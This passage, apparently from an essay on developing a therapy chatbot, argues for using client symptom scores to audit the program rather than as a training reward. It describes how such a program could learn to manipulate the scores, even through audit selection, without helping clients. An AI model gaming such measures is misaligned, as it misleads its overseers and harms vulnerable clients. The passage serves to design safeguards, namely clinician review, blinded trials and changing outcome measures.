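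It therefore seems safer to use symptom scores mainly to audit a program, not to train it. If the program never receives the scores as a reward, training can't directly reinforce manipulating them. The developer could train on clinicians' judgments of replies, then randomly assign clients to different versions and compare the results using blinded interviews, behavior and long follow-up. If clients did worse with the replies that clinicians preferred, the developer would learn that the clinicians' judgments needed correcting.

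An audit is still a form of selection, because a company that keeps the best-scoring version each time may, after enough rounds, have a program that is good at producing low symptom scores without necessarily helping clients. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, since the company makes a few choices a year instead of adjusting the program after every batch of conversations. Changing the outcome measures between audits and having clinicians read a random sample of the chosen version's conversations would make such a program easier to detect.
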